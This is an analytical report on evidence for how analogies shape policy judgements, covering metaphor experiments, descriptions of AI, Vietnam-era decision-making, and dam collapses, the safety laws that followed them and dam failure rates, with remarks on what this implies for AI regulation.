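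The effect has been hard to reproduce. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found it again when people chose from a list of measures. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, found no effect of the metaphor in any of four experiments with similar lists. They added a neutral version ("Crime is a problem") and versions without the crime report's other figurative language. In their largest experiment, with 1,026 people, they scored answers from 0 for reform to 2 for enforcement. The beast group averaged 1.05, the virus group 1.09 and the neutral group 1.10. In two of the experiments, they also asked for people's preferences beforehand. Reading about crime increased support for enforcement in both, whatever the wording, in one case from 0.75 to 1.15.

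Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that Steen and colleagues had misclassified one answer, neighborhood watch programs and community outreach, as enforcement. People rated it slightly closer to enforcement in 2011, but a new group rated it closer to reform by 2014. With the answer counted as reform, the largest of Steen's experiments and a new one by Thibodeau and Boroditsky both showed a small effect in the predicted direction. With it counted as enforcement, the combined data showed the reverse, with readers of the virus version favoring enforcement more. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had independent ratings to justify the change, but a result that changes direction with the classification of one answer is weak evidence.

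Their other new experiment is more convincing because it left out the disputed option. The 521 participants chose between more police patrols and education reform, and 61.0% of the beast group chose patrols, against 53.4% of the virus group. The effect size, Cohen's *w*, was 0.09, where 0.1 conventionally counts as small and 0.3 as medium. A two-way comparison like this one needs about 7.85/*w*² people, or roughly 970, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. With 521 people, the chance is only a little above 50%. We should therefore expect some replications to fail even if the effect is real, and studies that do find it will tend to overestimate its size.

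In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) reported reproducing the effect with 115 people, but their result is fragile. The *p*-value of 0.034 comes from a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference was also not significant when they used the original study's method of scoring answers that mixed reform and enforcement.

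In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky described the metaphor's effect as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. In their 2015 experiment with two options, the parties differed by 22 percentage points and the metaphor groups by less than 8. Together, the experiments suggest that a metaphor may shift a few percent of people on a question that is new to them, and that their existing politics matters considerably more.

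### Descriptions of AI

Most experiments on how people describe AI concern human-like language, such as saying that a model "thinks." Inie, Bender and colleagues (*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, 2024) randomly assigned 954 people to read product descriptions with or without such language and found no overall difference in trust. Hou, Hao and colleagues (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026) had US participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in human-like or neutral wording, and answer questions before and after. The wording made little difference to views on responsibility for harm, loss of control, replacement of workers, safety testing or AI's effect on society.

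A further 97 of the study's 815 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including a warning that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons." Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was very strong, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000. This means the answers were that many times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not, but it doesn't measure how far opinions moved. The factor for safety testing was 37, but that result is less secure than it looks, because participants answered different questions before and after reading, always in the same order. The nuclear comparison was one sentence among several pages of warnings, so its effect can't be separated from that of the rest.

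Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment that is consistent with this and that measured support for regulation, which Hou and colleagues did not. A representative sample of 2,142 Americans saw positive or negative messages about AI's environmental impact. The positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. But the messages made claims about what AI does, so readers may simply have been responding to new information.

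Metaphors can also work against the people who choose them. In the 2020 study *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, 260 people used a conversational agent that behaved the same way throughout, but the researchers described it with different metaphors, such as a toddler or an experienced butler. People rated the agent better after a metaphor that suggested low competence, perhaps because they expected less of it. Comparing AI with a powerful technology could likewise raise expectations that a product then fails to meet.

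None of these experiments isolates the effect of comparing AI with nuclear weapons or electricity, and no other known experiment does, although Hatz calls the nuclear analogy "particularly prevalent and influential." Surveys of the metaphors people already use can't show whether a comparison changes their judgement. *From tools to thieves* (2025) found that warm and human-like metaphors for AI had become more common among the public and were associated with greater trust, but people who already trust AI may prefer warmer metaphors. A proper test would give all participants the same facts about AI, vary only the historical comparison, include a version without one, and measure views on standards, licensing, a pause and a ban separately. If the effect is as small as in the latest crime experiment, the test would need well over a thousand participants.

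### Officials and the Vietnam War

Students who spend a few minutes reading about an invented city have little reason to resist a comparison, whereas officials deciding on a war have expert staff, colleagues who disagree and months to think. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) used declassified documents and interviews with participants to examine how such officials reasoned in 1965, when the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam and then sent large numbers of ground troops.

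The officials compared Vietnam with the failure to stop Hitler at Munich in 1938, with the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 and, above all, with Korea. In 1950 American troops had gone to defend South Korea after the communist North invaded. The comparison with Korea made Vietnam look like another case of aggression from the north, in which the stakes were high and American force could succeed. Korea was also a warning, because China had entered that war when American-led forces approached its border. Khong argues that this combination led officials to favor gradual bombing and a limited ground war over withdrawal or a much heavier attack.

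Officials settled early on comparing South Vietnam to Korea, and they kept the comparison after George Ball, the undersecretary of state, challenged it in a long memorandum in October 1964. Ball argued that South Korea had had a stable government and the backing of the United Nations, and had faced an open invasion, whereas South Vietnam had a weak government and an insurgency with local roots. Khong explains the officials' persistence with findings by psychologists, including Gilovich, that people pick a past case for its surface likeness and then interpret new information to fit it.

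According to Khong, the officials used the same analogies in secret memoranda and private meetings, where they had no public to persuade. He uses this to answer the objection that they had already decided to fight, to contain communism or protect American credibility, and used history to sell the decision. He adds that the lessons of Korea can explain both why the United States intervened and why it chose that form of intervention over harsher and milder ones, while containment can explain only why it intervened.

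The point about private use is weaker than it first appears, since officials also have to persuade one another. The point about the form of the intervention is better, but China still had the same government that had sent troops into Korea, so the Korean War was direct evidence of what that government might do. Officials could fear Chinese intervention without believing that the two wars were alike. Khong makes a good case that Korea influenced the choice among military options, but the documents cannot show what the officials would have done without the analogy.

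### Influence and error

A comparison can change a judgment without making it worse. In Gilovich's experiment, both groups had the same relevant facts, and their advice differed because of details that should not have mattered. This shows a fault in reasoning, but not which group gave the worse advice. The crime experiments show even less about error, because Addison is fictional and nobody can check whether it needed police or schools. In arguments about AI, a person who supports licensing after hearing about nuclear weapons may have been swayed by a frightening image, or may have considered for the first time what a hostile government could do with a powerful model. An experiment that records only support for licensing cannot distinguish between these explanations.

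Khong studied a decision about the Vietnam War that had turned out badly, so his study cannot show how often analogies mislead. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted a surprise air strike on the Soviet missiles. His brother Robert likened that plan to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, and the president chose a naval blockade instead. The comparison drew attention to a serious objection to the air strike, although the two situations had little else in common.

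## Case reports of dam collapses and the laws that followed

Most of the evidence on whether earlier rules would have prevented dam collapses comes from official inquiries and forensic reports. These were written to explain single failures, so they provide a good deal of information about causes but much less about how well any system of regulation works in general.

### St. Francis, 1928

The city of Los Angeles built the St. Francis Dam between 1924 and 1926 to store a year's supply of water. William Mulholland, the self-taught chief engineer of the city's water bureau, chose the site. His staff adapted the design of a dam they had planned a year earlier for another canyon, then raised the new one twice, by 10 feet each time, as the city's water use grew. *St. Francis Dam (California, 1928)* reports that they never widened the base in proportion. Rogers explains in *The 1928 St. Francis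 Dam Failure* that Mulholland saved money by having his staff do all the calculations without outside review. *Who designed the ill-fated St. Francis Dam* adds that nobody calculated whether the dam would be stable.

Two dams near San Diego failed in January 1916, killing 38 people, and in 1917 California put many dams under its state engineer. But Rogers's *Brief Overview of Dam Safety Legislation in California* recounts that the law exempted cities with their own engineering departments, so the state had no authority to check those cities' dams.

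On the morning of March 12, 1928, the damkeeper reported dirty water running down the slope at the dam's western end. Dirty water can mean that a leak is washing away the foundation. Mulholland and his deputy arrived at about 11 a.m. and found that the leak was clear at its source and only picked up dirt from loose soil farther down. They spent an hour and a half on the dam, saw nothing that worried them and drove back to Los Angeles. The dam collapsed just before midnight. Mulholland's test was sensible, but it could only detect erosion that had already started, so it could not reveal a weak foundation or replace the missing calculations.

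The flood ran 52 miles to the sea. Less than two weeks later, *Report of the Commission Appointed by Governor C. C. Young*, by the engineers and geologists Wiley, Louderback and colleagues, listed 236 known dead and 200 missing. The official toll later came to 432, which leaves out an unknown number of Mexican farm workers.

The commission blamed the foundations. The rock under the western end looked solid when dry, but a piece the size of an orange usually fell apart within an hour in water. Years earlier, Mulholland's own workers had dug test pits in this rock and seen the sides crumble when the pits filled with water, although engineers could not yet explain why. *St. Francis Dam (California, 1928)* compares the design with a 1923 handbook, which accepted only firm, hard rock under concrete dams more than 200 feet high, and finds it far below the standard of the time. Rogers is more lenient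 because many non-federal dams of the early 1920s had similar faults. Both judgments can be right, since the knowledge existed but many builders ignored it, and Mulholland had no reviewer who could insist that he use it.

Later investigators revised the commission's account and think the collapse began at the eastern end, where the dam rested against an ancient landslide. *St. Francis Dam (California, 1928)* also suggests the commission played down doubts about concrete dams because California's representatives were trying to get the future Hoover Dam through Congress. But the commission's main recommendation did not depend on where the collapse began. Wiley and colleagues wanted the state to supervise all such dams because the builders got the benefits, while failures hurt people who had no control over the design.

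California changed its law in August 1929, 17 months after the collapse. The new act ended the exemption for cities and gave the state engineer authority over every non-federal dam above a certain size, along with $200,000 to examine them all within three years. By November 1931 the state had inspected 827 dams and found that the problem went beyond one overconfident engineer. A third of the dams were adequate, a third needed further study and a third needed repairs or changes, often because the spillway (the channel that lets floodwater past a dam) was too small.

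The state also used its new power to stop a project. Los Angeles County had started work in San Gabriel Canyon on what would have been the world's highest and largest concrete dam. In November 1929 an independent panel convened by the state engineer concluded that the county could not build it "without creating a menace to life and property," and the county canceled its contract. It later built a rockfill dam a mile downstream. This is a good example of licensing blocking a dangerous design without ending dam building in the canyon.

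### Buffalo Creek, Teton and Kelly Barnes, 1972–1977

On February 26, 1972, a dam above Buffalo Creek in West Virginia collapsed after several days of rain. A subsidiary of the Pittston coal company had built it by dumping mine waste across the valley onto soft sludge, without a proper spillway. The flood broke through two more waste dams and wrecked all or part of 17 communities. *The Buffalo Creek Flood and Disaster* (West Virginia Office of the Governor, 1973) reports at least 118 dead and seven missing, while later accounts give 125 dead.

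Under federal mine rules, which called for weekly inspections, the owner was mainly responsible for checking the dam. A resident had written to the governor in 1968 to warn that the dam could fail. Four days before the flood, a federal mine inspector found it satisfactory. On the morning of the flood, a company official told sheriff's deputies that the situation was under control.

According to MSHA, the federal mine safety agency, the governor's commission found that Pittston had shown "flagrant disregard for the safety of residents." Pittston officials called the flood an act of God. Survivors and victims' families settled with the company for $13.5 million, or about $13,000 each after legal fees. West Virginia sued for $100 million and accepted $1 million in 1977. It later had to pay the federal government $9.5 million for recovery work, according to Adams, so the state lost money despite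 the settlement.

Congress passed the National Dam Inspection Act in August 1972, less than six months after the flood. The act required the Army Corps of Engineers to list the country's non-federal dams above a certain size, inspect those whose failure could kill people, and propose a national program. According to C+S Engineer, Congress then failed to provide enough money for the inspections. The act also left out dams belonging to the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that had built many of the largest dams in the American West.

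The Bureau of Reclamation's Teton Dam in Idaho, a 305-foot earth dam, failed on June 5, 1976, while its reservoir was filling for the first time, and 11 people died. The rock beneath it was full of open cracks, and the Bureau had packed a trench in that rock with windblown silt, which water easily washes away. An independent panel of engineers concluded that water had come through the cracks and eroded the silt from inside. The panel blamed the design, which relied on sealing the rock with grout and had no other protection if the seal leaked.

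Nobody outside the Bureau had to approve that design. Government geologists had raised concerns about the site in 1973, but mainly about earthquakes, which played no part in the failure. Workers had not finished the main outlet, so the Bureau could not hold the lake down during the spring runoff, and the water rose at about three times the usual limit of a foot a day. Small springs appeared below the dam two days before the collapse. On the last morning, workers saw a muddy leak about five hours before the dam broke, which gave most people downstream time to leave.

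Teton suggests that expertise is not enough to prevent a dam failure. The Bureau had far more experience with large dams than a coal company did, and more than Mulholland had with concrete ones, but like Los Angeles, it reviewed its own work. Congress responded in 1978 with the Reclamation Safety of Dams Act, which authorized $100 million for repairs to the Bureau's existing dams. The Bureau also began having outside experts review its designs.

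Inspections of non-federal dams were still pending when the Kelly Barnes Dam broke on November 6, 1977, above a Bible college at Toccoa Falls, Georgia. The flood swept through part of the campus, including a trailer park, and killed 39 people, according to Crisp, Fox and colleagues in *The 1977 Toccoa Flood*. The college owned the old earth dam and no longer used it to generate power. TheStructuralEngineer.info's *40 years after Kelly Barnes dam failure* describes it as neglected for years and covered with trees. Georgia had no dam safety law, so no state official had a duty to inspect it. The people who looked at the dam in heavy rain shortly after midnight, less than an hour before it failed, were not specialists, according to the National Research Council's *Reconnaissance Report on the Failure of Kelly Barnes Lake Dam*. Federal investigators could not settle on a single cause, but they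 suspected the steep downstream slope and water seeping through the dam.

A month later President Carter secured $15 million and ordered the inspections to begin. By 1981 the Corps had inspected about 8,800 dams and judged a third of them unsafe. Georgia passed its own dam safety law in 1978.

C+S Engineer suggests that the Toccoa Falls disaster might not have happened if Congress had followed up on the 1972 act with funding. An inspector would certainly have noticed the trees. But the act only let the Corps report its findings and give advice, and Georgia had no agency that could order repairs. The Corps might have persuaded the college to drain the lake or move the trailers, but nobody could have forced it to.

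### Brumadinho, 2019

On January 25, 2019, a dam holding iron ore waste collapsed at a mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. Many of them worked for the mine's owner, Vale, and were having lunch in a canteen below the dam. The company had raised the dam in stages over decades, building each new wall partly on top of the waste behind the previous one. This "upstream" method is cheap, but it makes the dam's stability depend on the strength of the waste.

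An expert panel hired by Vale's lawyers attributed the collapse to static liquefaction, in which loose, wet material suddenly loses its strength and flows. Monitoring instruments had detected no clear sign that the dam was about to fail, but engineers had calculated a low factor of safety, which is a slope's strength divided by the load pulling it down. A slope with a factor of 1 is on the point of failing. TÜV SÜD, the German firm Vale had hired to audit the dam, certified it as stable in 2018 despite calculating a factor of 1.09 for liquefaction. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3.

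Brazilian law required dam stability certificates but let mining companies choose and pay their auditors. In May 2018 a TÜV SÜD engineer wrote to colleagues that the dam might not pass, and predicted that Vale would then press them on whether they would sign. Prosecutors say Vale had already replaced another consultancy that would not accept such a low safety factor. In 2020 prosecutors charged 16 people from the two companies with homicide. Both companies have denied wrongdoing, and TÜV SÜD maintains that its certificate met the legal standards of the time.

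Brazil had also had a warning in 2015, when the Fundão dam, owned by a joint venture of Vale and the mining company BHP, failed by the same mechanism and killed 19 people. Citizens in the state of Minas Gerais proposed a stricter law, but it stalled in the state legislature until a month after the Brumadinho collapse, when legislators passed it. The national mining agency also banned upstream dams within weeks of the collapse, and Congress wrote the ban into federal law in 2020.

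### Edenville, 2020, and Michigan since

On May 19, 2020, the Edenville Dam in Michigan failed through static liquefaction, which has been rare in dams that store water and which their engineers have seldom considered. The flood then destroyed the Sanford Dam downstream. In *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams*, the independent team that investigated for the federal regulator (France, Alvi and colleagues, 2022) traced the weakness to the 1920s, when the builders ignored their own specifications and left parts of the embankment as loose sand with steep slopes. The rain before the failure was heavy but not extreme. It produced a flood expected only once in 100 to 200 years because the ground was saturated and partly frozen. The lake rose about three feet above its previous record but was still at least a foot below the top of the dam when a section of the embankment gave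 way in less than 10 seconds.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses private hydroelectric dams, had regulated Edenville for about three decades. Engineers had known since 1978 that its spillways could not pass the probable maximum flood, the worst flood plausible for the area. FERC pressed successive owners to enlarge the spillways, which would have cost $5 million to $10 million, but the dams did not earn enough from electricity to pay for the work. Every penalty available to FERC would have reduced the owner's income further. In September 2018 FERC revoked the license, which ended power generation at Edenville but did not make the dam safer.

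Responsibility then passed to the state. Michigan requires most dams that could kill people to withstand only a 200-year flood, and a handful to withstand half of the probable maximum flood, according to Bridge Michigan. But the state could order an owner to breach a dam, which FERC could do only in an emergency. The state had regulated Edenville for less than two years and was still assessing the dam when it failed. A local public body was arranging to buy the dams and pay for improvements.

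France and colleagues estimated that, because the dam's gates opened only partway, the chance of a flood rising above the top of the dam was more than 1 in 200 each year. Over 30 years, the chance is at least about 14% (1 − 0.995³⁰). The engineers involved had thought such a flood very unlikely.

The forensic evidence points more to money than to Michigan's weak standards, which news reports have partly blamed for the disaster. The stricter federal standard had applied for most of three decades, and no owner came close to meeting it. That standard may even have been a distraction, since France and colleagues found that engineers concentrated on the extreme flood in the rules and overlooked the danger from more common floods.

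They called the failures "foreseeable and preventable." Such verdicts are easier to reach afterwards, and few engineers in 2019 would have predicted static liquefaction at a dam like this. But even without that prediction, an ordinary stability calculation, which nobody did for the section that failed, would have shown that the slope was too steep. The owner could have afforded to flatten or support it, as had already been done elsewhere on the dam.

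No one died when the Edenville dam collapsed, largely because the county emergency manager distrusted the dam operator's reports and ordered evacuations the night before. She did not strictly follow the emergency plan, which on one reading required her to wait until the dam failed.

The flood still forced more than 10,000 people from their homes and did about $200 million in damage. The owner declared bankruptcy, and taxpayers have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on rebuilding the dams. *Region recovering as lakes on Tittabawassee refill after Edenville Dam disaster* (Samilton, 2026) reported that the lakes were refilling in November 2026. Stoneman (2026) complains that Michigan leaves towns to pay for dam failures they had little power to prevent. California's commission made much the same complaint in 1928.

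A Michigan task force recommended reforms in February 2021, but the bill based on its work never got out of committee, according to WCMU (2026). The state has spent $44.5 million on 56 dam projects since 2021, though officials estimate the need at $1 billion. The counties, which own dozens of dams, accepted the case for higher standards but objected to the cost.

After record snow and heavy rain in the spring of 2026, the governor declared an emergency at the Cheboygan dam on April 10. By April 21, officials had reported five dam failures (Daily Press, *Private dam receives violations from the state after failure in April*, 2026). That summer, both chambers of the legislature passed reform bills and a budget that included $9 million for repairs and four more positions in the dam safety office. The Michigan Chamber of Commerce argued that the state has no power over federally licensed dams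 (Michigan Public, 2026), so the division of authority between state and federal regulators, which had mattered at Edenville, was still in dispute.

On December 1, 2026, the Michigan House voted 88 to 9 to approve the second of the two bills and sent it to Governor Gretchen Whitmer for signature (Hermani, 2026, *Michigan dam safety reforms sent to Gretchen Whitmer for signature*). Together, the bills raise flood standards, increase inspections and require owners to prove that they can maintain their dams. The last requirement addresses what went wrong at Edenville, where a regulator spent decades demanding work that the owners could not pay for.

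### The record of outside checks

Outside review failed at Brumadinho, but it can work, as it did when a panel stopped the San Gabriel dam. The state had chosen that panel, and the county could not replace it with a more agreeable one. By contrast, Vale could choose its own auditor at Brumadinho, and it needed a signature to keep the mine's paperwork in order.

Brazilian auditors became less willing to certify dams once colleagues faced prison. At the first deadline for certificates after the collapse, 56 mining dams had no valid declaration of stability, either because engineers would not vouch for them or because the owners sent nothing, and the regulator shut them down. Some of those engineers may have become too cautious rather than more honest, so the number does not show how many earlier certificates were wrong, but it suggests that many of them depended on who would bear the blame.

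Better evidence on how payment affects inspectors comes from outside dam safety. In a randomized trial published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory ordinarily hired its own auditor. In the trial, some factories were instead assigned an auditor at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked a sample of their readings. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the trial changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the effect was due to payment alone.

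Honest reviewers can also miss problems. Tests at Edenville had repeatedly found loose sand, yet until 2005 the engineers responsible for the dam believed that the builders had compacted it. In 2017, the spillway failure at Oroville, in California, led to the evacuation of more than 180,000 people. Inspectors had visited regularly, but nobody had taken a new look at the original design and construction. France and colleagues recommend full reviews that include design and construction, done by people who are not bound by earlier conclusions. FERC has required such reviews since 2022, but states regulate more than 90% of American dams, and most states still rely heavily on periodic visual inspections.

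Even reviewers chosen by the owner can be effective when the public is watching. After the St. Francis Dam collapsed, people living below Los Angeles's almost identical dam above Hollywood demanded that the city drain or remove it. The city appointed three review panels between 1928 and 1931, and the state convened another. Los Angeles then permanently lowered the lake to just over half its former volume and piled 330,000 cubic yards of earth against the dam. Rogers calls the result one of the most conservative dams in California.

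### Whether disasters produce laws

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden disaster that draws public attention to a problem and opens a chance to change the law. In Thomas Birkland's definition, such an event is rare and harmful, and the public and officials learn of it at almost the same time. The theory predicts only an opportunity for change, and three older disasters show how long the change can take.

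The Dale Dyke Dam in England failed in 1864, as its reservoir was filling for the first time, and killed about 240 people in and around Sheffield. The coroner's jury asked Parliament for regular government inspections of all such works. Parliament passed no general law until 1930, after dam failures in 1925 had killed 16 people in the Welsh village of Dolgarrog.

The South Fork Dam in Pennsylvania belonged to a club of wealthy businessmen. Earlier owners had removed its discharge pipes, and the club lowered the top of the dam and put fish screens across the spillway. An engineer from a local ironworks reported defects in 1880, but the club's president assured the ironworks that people downstream were in no danger. The dam failed in 1889 and killed more than 2,200 people, most of them in Johnstown. Pennsylvania did not require permits for dams until 1913, two years after the Austin Dam collapse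 killed 78 people.

In August 1975 a typhoon destroyed the Banqiao Dam and dozens of others in Henan, China. Estimates of the dead range from 26,000 to well over 170,000, depending on whether they include the famine and disease that followed. This one event heavily affects comparisons of hydropower with other energy sources. The hydrologist Chen Xing had criticized the region's dam building in the 1950s and lost his post. The government kept the scale of the disaster secret for years, so it could not draw the public attention that Birkland's theory depends on. China issued national regulations on dam safety in 1991.

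| Collapse | Deaths | Next general law or program | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dale Dyke, 1864 | About 240 | British reservoir safety act, 1930 | 66 years |
| South Fork, 1889 | More than 2,200 | Pennsylvania dam permits, 1913 | 24 years |
| St. Francis, 1928 | At least 432 | State control extended to city dams, 1929 | 17 months |
| Buffalo Creek, 1972 | 125 | National Dam Inspection Act, 1972 | 5 months |
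| Banqiao, 1975 | 26,000 to over 170,000 | Chinese dam safety regulations, 1991 | Over 15 years |
| Teton, 1976 | 11 | Reclamation Safety of Dams Act, 1978 | 29 months |
| Kelly Barnes, 1977 | 39 | Federal inspections funded, 1977 | 1 month |
| Brumadinho, 2019 | 270 | Minas Gerais dam safety law, 2019 | 1 month |
| Edenville, 2020 | None | Michigan reform bills passed, 2026 | 6½ years |

The number of deaths does not explain these delays. The two quickest responses, after Kelly Barnes and Brumadinho, came where officials already had a law or a draft to work from. California could likewise extend an act it had passed in 1917. This gives some support to drafting rules for AI before a disaster, even if they cannot pass yet. But Michigan also had a draft ready in 2021 and did nothing with it for years, perhaps because nobody had died and the repairs were expensive. These explanations are tentative,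 because nine cases from four countries over 150 years are not enough to test them.

Passing a law quickly does not ensure that it protects people. The law that followed Buffalo Creek was among the fastest to pass, but it was still unfunded when people died at Toccoa Falls. Once a statute passes, legislators must still decide every year to pay inspectors, long after public attention has moved on. *Aging Dams, Forgotten Perils* (Farber, 2019) cited a federal list of nine states, including Georgia, that could not require emergency plans for their most dangerous dams.

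Laws written after a disaster also tend to cover the kind of dam that has just failed. California's 1929 act covered the cities, which its 1917 act had left out. In December 1963 the Baldwin Hills Reservoir in Los Angeles failed on live television and killed five people. In 1965 the state extended its supervision to reservoirs that, like Baldwin Hills, did not dam a stream.

A regulator with enough authority can learn from a near-failure before a flood occurs. In 1971 an earthquake shook down much of the Lower San Fernando Dam, above Los Angeles, but no water escaped. California then listed 59 other dams at risk of similar damage, and by 1983 engineers had reassessed 53 of them. They expected 28 to perform satisfactorily and marked seven for major alteration or replacement. House's article *In Michigan, 100K live downstream of old, decrepit dams* (2026) describes a less encouraging case.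 In 2018 emergency crews saved the LaBarge Dam in Michigan with truckloads of sand. Eight years later FERC, which regulates the dam, still reported seepage, deteriorated gates and a spillway too small for a major flood.

These cases are all famous failures, which limits what we can infer from them. Owners checked their own work at several of the dams that fell, but they also did so at thousands of dams that are still standing. If 80% of all dams had no outside review, we would expect about 80% of failed dams to have had no outside review, even if review made no difference. The sample also exaggerates how often disasters lead to reform, because people are more likely to remember a disaster that led to a new law. It leaves out dams that flooded empty valleys and dams that an inspector had repaired in time, because neither kind gets a commission of inquiry.

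## Failure rates of dams and deaths per unit of energy

Failure rates make it easier to judge whether regulation improves dam safety, because they include the dams that are still standing. Engineers usually count failures per dam-year, which is one dam standing for one year, so 100 dams standing for 50 years contribute 5,000 dam-years. Dam failures also come up in the argument about nuclear power that holding back a frightening technology can kill more people than the technology would have. Some writers have extended this argument to AI.

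### Failures by period of construction

The broadest figures come from the International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD), an association of dam engineers. ICOLD (2019) listed 322 failures up to May 2018, nearly all at dams that were at least 15 meters high or held back large reservoirs. The list leaves out dams that store mine waste, such as the one at Brumadinho.

| Built | Dams | Failed by 2018 | Share that failed | Share that failed in first five years |
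|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 or earlier | 1,588 | 67 | 4.22% | 1.3% |
| 1901–1925 | 2,220 | 73 | 3.29% | 1.7% |
| 1926–1950 | 3,567 | 41 | 1.15% | 0.53% |
| 1951–1975 | 12,349 | 73 | 0.59% | 0.35% |
| 1976–2000 | 11,105 | 32 | 0.29% | 0.17% |
| After 2000 | 2,641 | 10 | 0.38% | 0.38% |

Older dams have had longer to fail: a century for one built in 1910, but less than 30 years for one built in 1990. The International Hydropower Association, in *Dam safety*, asks whether age alone explains the improvement in an older version of these figures. The last column compares dams at the same age by multiplying the share that failed by the fraction of those failures that came in a dam's first five years, which is about half in most periods. The share that failed early still fell tenfold between the first and last quarters of the twentieth century, so age cannot be the whole explanation.

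Better engineering probably explains much of the rest. In 1925 Karl Terzaghi published the book that founded soil mechanics, the study of how soil behaves under load and water pressure. Builders learned to compact earth dams properly and to keep seeping water from carrying the soil away. But California and Britain also began supervising dams more strictly around 1930, and early failures fell by about two-thirds between the first and second quarters of the century. Worldwide totals don't show how much each cause contributed. The two causes also overlap, because officials need reliable science to review a design.

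Changes in reporting also distort the figures. There were ten failures among dams built after 2000, but we would expect only four or five if these dams had failed as rarely in their early years as those built just before. ICOLD suggests that the internet may have made failures easier to find. If so, the records for earlier periods are missing more failures, and the real improvement was larger than the table shows. ICOLD also dropped some 23,800 Asian dams from its comparisons because it has records of failure for only 0.19% of Asian dams, compared with about 0.8% in Europe and more than 1% in Africa and the Americas. The University of Waterloo's *Historical frequency and impact of dam failures* gives lower and upper estimates of both the number of dams built and the number that failed, because the data are so incomplete.

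American records have the same problem. *Estimated Rates of Failure for Dams in the United States* (Dupuis, de Melo and Rix, 2023) combines the national dam inventory with a database of failures and estimates 2,694 failures in 5.63 million dam-years, or 0.00048 per dam-year. Taken at face value, its estimates show that the newest dams fail most often, with a rate of 0.00144 for those built after 1990, compared with 0.0012 for those built before 1920 and 0.00019 for those built between 1950 and 1970.

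The failure rate of modern dams is high partly because the dams are young. The rate was 0.00183 a year in a dam's first five years, fell to 0.00026 between ages 20 and 50, and rose again to 0.00061 after a century. At the average rate for each age, a dam would have about 0.0008 failures a year over its first 20 years, so youth accounts for roughly half of the modern figure. Dupuis and colleagues attribute the high figure mainly to more diligent reporting. They tried to correct for lost records by assuming that the share of failures that kill people has stayed constant, but they call that assumption dubious and treat their rates as rough approximations. The effect of age is also uncertain. About 41% of failures in their data came in a dam's first ten years, but *Dam Failures in the U.S.*, from Stanford's National Performance of Dams Program, puts the share at about 12%.

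### Expected failures in a national stock

The United States has more than 90,000 dams. At the rate Dupuis and colleagues found, 0.00048 failures per dam per year, about 43 of them would fail each year. Older studies collected by NS Energy give rates from 0.00004 in Japan to 0.0007 in one American survey, which would mean 4 to 63 failures a year. NPDP finds that fewer than 4% of American dam failures kill anyone, so fewer than two of the 43 would be fatal.

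The same multiplication can mislead for a subgroup of dams. According to FEMA, the US emergency management agency, almost 17,000 American dams are "high-hazard," meaning that their failure could kill people. At the average rate, eight of these would fail every year. But 1,546 of the 1,645 failures in NPDP's database happened at dams less than 15 meters high, and many states inspect high-hazard dams more often than others, so the average rate for all dams is the wrong one to use for them.

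Failures also come in clusters. In October 2015 a single storm in South Carolina destroyed more dams than would fail in the whole country in a year at the average rate.

### Strong and weak state programs

South Carolina had one of the weakest dam safety programs in the country when that storm arrived. SCDES (2025), the state's environmental agency, reports that 49 regulated dams failed, and that the state had fewer than four full-time-equivalent employees overseeing more than 2,300. The state generally budgeted less than $200,000 a year, or under $83 per dam, according to SC Lawyer's *How a Lack of Regulation Turned into a Big Dam Problem* (2016), although officials objected that this covered only one employee's salary. North Carolina had more than 20 staff and about $2.2 million for 3,444 dams, or roughly $640 per dam, according to E&E News' *Carolinas race to bolster fragile dams*. WUNC's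 *North Carolina Avoids Dam Failure This Time Around* (2015) reported that North Carolina had avoided the dam failures that occurred in South Carolina.

The two states had different weather, so this comparison is weaker evidence for regulation than it looks. NPDP's *October 2015 South Carolina Dam Failures* describes a flood expected once in 1,000 years across much of South Carolina. A year later Hurricane Matthew brought heavy rain to North Carolina, and at least 17 dams burst there, according to Claims Journal (2016). That was about 0.5% of the state's dams, compared with about 2% in South Carolina in 2015. Inspectors knew which dams could fail catastrophically and watched them during the storm so that they could call for evacuations. The state attributed none of its 27 deaths to a dam failure. North Carolina's stronger program may have saved lives in this way even where dams failed.

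Counts of dam failures vary by source. WUNC reported 14 in South Carolina soon after the storm, NPDP lists 36, including four at unregulated dams, and SCDES reports 49 at regulated dams alone. A state with few inspectors will probably miss more failures, which would make its program look better than it is. PBS's *In an era of extreme weather concerns grow over dam safety* reported that Oklahoma had three full-time inspectors for 4,621 dams and Alabama had no program. Alabama has since created one that is voluntary for owners, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE). Georgia has the most failures in NPDP's records, but that could be due to its storms, its number of dams or careful record-keeping. A better test of state programs would compare similar dams on either side of a state line in the same storm, but no published study seems to have done this.

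### Britain and the rule of three

Britain has a longer record under a single national law. *Lessons from historical dam incidents* (Charles, Tedd and Warren, 2011) lists 14 dam disasters between 1799 and 1925 that killed 427 people. The Reservoirs (Safety Provisions) Act of 1930 required owners to have all but small reservoirs inspected by an engineer from an approved panel. A 1975 act added public registers and made local authorities responsible for enforcement. No British dam failure killed anyone between 1925 and the list's publication in 2011.

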